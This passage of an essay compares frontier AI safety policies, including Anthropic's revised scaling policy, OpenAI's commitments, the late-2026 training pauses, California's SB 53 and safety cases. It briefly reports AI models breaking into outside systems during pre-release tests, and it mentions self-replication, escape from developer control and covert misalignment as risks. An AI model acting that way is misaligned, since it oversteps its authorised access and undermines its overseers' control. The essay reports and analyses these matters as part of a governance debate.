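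### Which steps can anyone fix in advance?

Anthropic's experience provides evidence for both sides. In October 2024 it described safeguards it was still building for models that might help people make chemical or biological weapons. The safeguards included limits on access, filters that check questions and answers in real time, later monitoring, and a quick response when someone gets round the filters. In 2026 it said similar protections were in use. When Anthropic announced *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, it cited these safeguards, which it calls ASL-3, as evidence that requirements set in advance can be feasible.

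Other early requirements worked less well. The 2023 policy required comprehensive tests every three months. Anthropic found that this led its teams to put frequent testing ahead of thorough work, so it changed the interval to six months. The company had also planned to require stricter safeguards if a model could copy itself and survive without human help, but later decided that the level of ability it had chosen wasn't dangerous enough to require them. Anthropic now considers a fixed list of controls for future models "overly rigid" and instead asks for a strong argument about each model's risks when the time comes.

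The right answer may depend on the problem. For misuse, Anthropic knew what an attacker would try to do and could measure whether its protections stopped them. It wanted an internal method that could find weaknesses in its weapons filters at least as well as all the outside testers it offered rewards to, but was only moderately confident that it would succeed. By October, its automated system had matched or beaten the best human submission in all 24 comparisons, taking one or two days when people took weeks or months.

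Alignment was harder to plan for. Anthropic could check whether it had published an assessment on time, but this didn't show whether it had chosen the right one. This experience fits Anthropic's 2023 argument that trial and revision matter more than a detailed research plan, but it covers only one year at one company, and the company graded itself.

Anyone who wants better evidence could ask companies to register their intended steps now, then have independent researchers check in a few years whether each step was completed and whether it still made sense. If alignment goals often passed both checks, Anthropic would have less reason to keep its plans so open to change.

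### Do promises change what companies do?

Someone who thinks promises work can find support in both cases. OpenAI named a figure, so a journalist could compare it with what the team received. On this view, the promise failed because OpenAI gave no yearly amounts and made nobody responsible for providing them, and a better promise would fix both. At Anthropic, the old policy seems to have helped staff coordinate the work on safeguards. The company calls this a "forcing function" and hopes the roadmap will have the same effect.

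Dropping a promise can also hurt people who relied on it. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on, and so made it harder for AI companies and governments to trust one another. He still thanks Anthropic for announcing the change in advance.

Someone who doubts promises can cite the same cases. OpenAI published a figure and a deadline, but neither protected the team. Anthropic dropped its pledge before it had to choose between pausing alone and letting less careful companies take the lead, saying the choice looked likely enough to prepare for. Mowshowitz says that Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic after it made the original commitments, now thinks such specific commitments were a mistake and prefers aspirational goals.

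In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, researchers at the AI governance institute GovAI also preferred honesty about constraints to commitments that a company wouldn't follow. But they worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

In another post, Mowshowitz described the new policy as a plan of action rather than a set of commitments. Many critics complain that companies have an approach but no plan, so they treat "plan" as a stronger word than "approach". Mowshowitz treated it as weaker than "commitment", because a company can change its plan whenever it likes. He wrote "We need new words for things" about the roadmap's "public goals".

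Anthropic provided new evidence on 30 November 2026. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company paused general releases of new advanced models and moved the start of its next training run from November to January. Dario Amodei called the six-week training delay a proactive step, not a response to a particular danger. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* reports that the company also moved more than 100 additional technical staff to safety-related work.

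Anthropic's pause looks like good evidence that a company will slow down without a strict rule that forces it to, but there are two reasons for caution. First, Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that Anthropic's shares jumped on the news, so safety may not have conflicted with the share price. Second, Anthropic's safety framework may have played some part. Earlier that month, Techkoll (2026) reported in *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen*, a short summary of a Financial Times report, that Anthropic had activated part of the framework.

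Amodei's other announcement supports Anthropic's claim that competition limits what it will do alone. The company will try waiting 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help develop more powerful ones. Amodei wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days. *Entrepreneur* doesn't report any promise by Anthropic to wait that long without the law.

eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. An unreleased model had got into outside systems during a test. This incident seems to have influenced the decision to pause more than any date on a roadmap.

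To find out whether promises matter, people would have to look at decisions where a company had to give something up to keep one. They would need to know whether executives delayed a profitable model because of a published condition, or whether a safety team got more computing power because the company had named a figure. Outsiders can rarely tell, but the evaluators now working inside Anthropic might be able to, if they can see what the executives considered and publish what they find.

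### Documents defined by their contents

AI companies call their rules for dangerous models by different names, including "Responsible Scaling Policy", "Preparedness Framework" and "Frontier Safety Framework". METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve such policies and compares what they contain. Lawmakers and safety engineers have gone further and defined a type of document by what it must contain.

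California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires large developers to publish a "frontier AI framework", which it defines as written technical and organisational protocols for assessing, managing and reducing catastrophic risks. A developer must explain how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, what protections it applies, and how it reviews them before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company. The framework must also cover security, outside assessment, serious incidents and internal governance. A document that contains all this is a frontier AI framework under the law, whatever the company calls it.

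The law also replaces some vague words with numbers. It defines a catastrophic risk as one involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, including one in which a model escapes its developer's control. Developers must follow their own frameworks and publish their reasons for any material change. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it went public in November, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, so the fine alone would hardly deter it.

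A company's best-known safety document may not be the one it publishes to comply with the law. OpenAI (2026) issued a separate Frontier Governance Framework and says its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond current legal requirements. Anthropic also addresses SB 53's definitions in separate documents. A reader who wants to know whether a promise is legally enforceable has to check which document contains it.

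A safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe, is also defined by its contents. Its author has to state a claim, support it with evidence and explain why the evidence is enough. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) specifies that the argument must be defensible and must concern deployment in a given context. Safety-critical industries used safety cases long before AI companies did.

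Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has much the same form. In its analysis of misaligned models, Anthropic makes eight main claims. One is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Another is that Anthropic is very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere. Four smaller claims support this one, including one based on experience with earlier models. A critic can accept three of these and dispute the other, which is much harder to do with a general statement of principles.

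In September 2026 OpenAI published its own guidelines, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. As the title indicates, OpenAI is applying safety cases to training as well as deployment. This is useful because AI models have broken into other companies' systems during tests before release, and an argument that a model is safe to release would come too late to prevent that.

The two definitions settle different parts of the four disputes.

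| Dispute | SB 53's framework | Safety case |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Unresolved: a developer doesn't have to say how it would control superintelligence | Unresolved: the argument covers a particular system and use |
| Ownership | Mostly resolved: the duty falls on the company, though it decides who can halt work | Unresolved unless someone with authority must accept the argument |
| Foresight | Unresolved: the developer chooses its thresholds and can revise them | Partly resolved: the developer can choose its methods later but must justify them before going ahead |
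| Commitment | Partly resolved: the developer must follow its framework, but can rewrite it | Unresolved unless a failed argument stops the work |

Much depends on who judges a safety case. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic promises to make a good argument and then decides for itself whether it has made one. Anthropic concedes that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment, and thinks the best solution is probably for third parties to decide which arguments are adequate. OpenAI wants mandatory rules too. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) calls for national safety requirements based on what models can do. An outside judge with the power to stop a training run would make a safety case much more like the hospital's rule for cancelling operations.

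Such a judge wouldn't resolve the dispute over scope. California could add a section on superintelligence to its list, and every large developer would then have to write one. Shah could still say that nobody knows enough to fill it in properly, and the institute could reply that a company that doesn't know enough shouldn't be building superintelligence.
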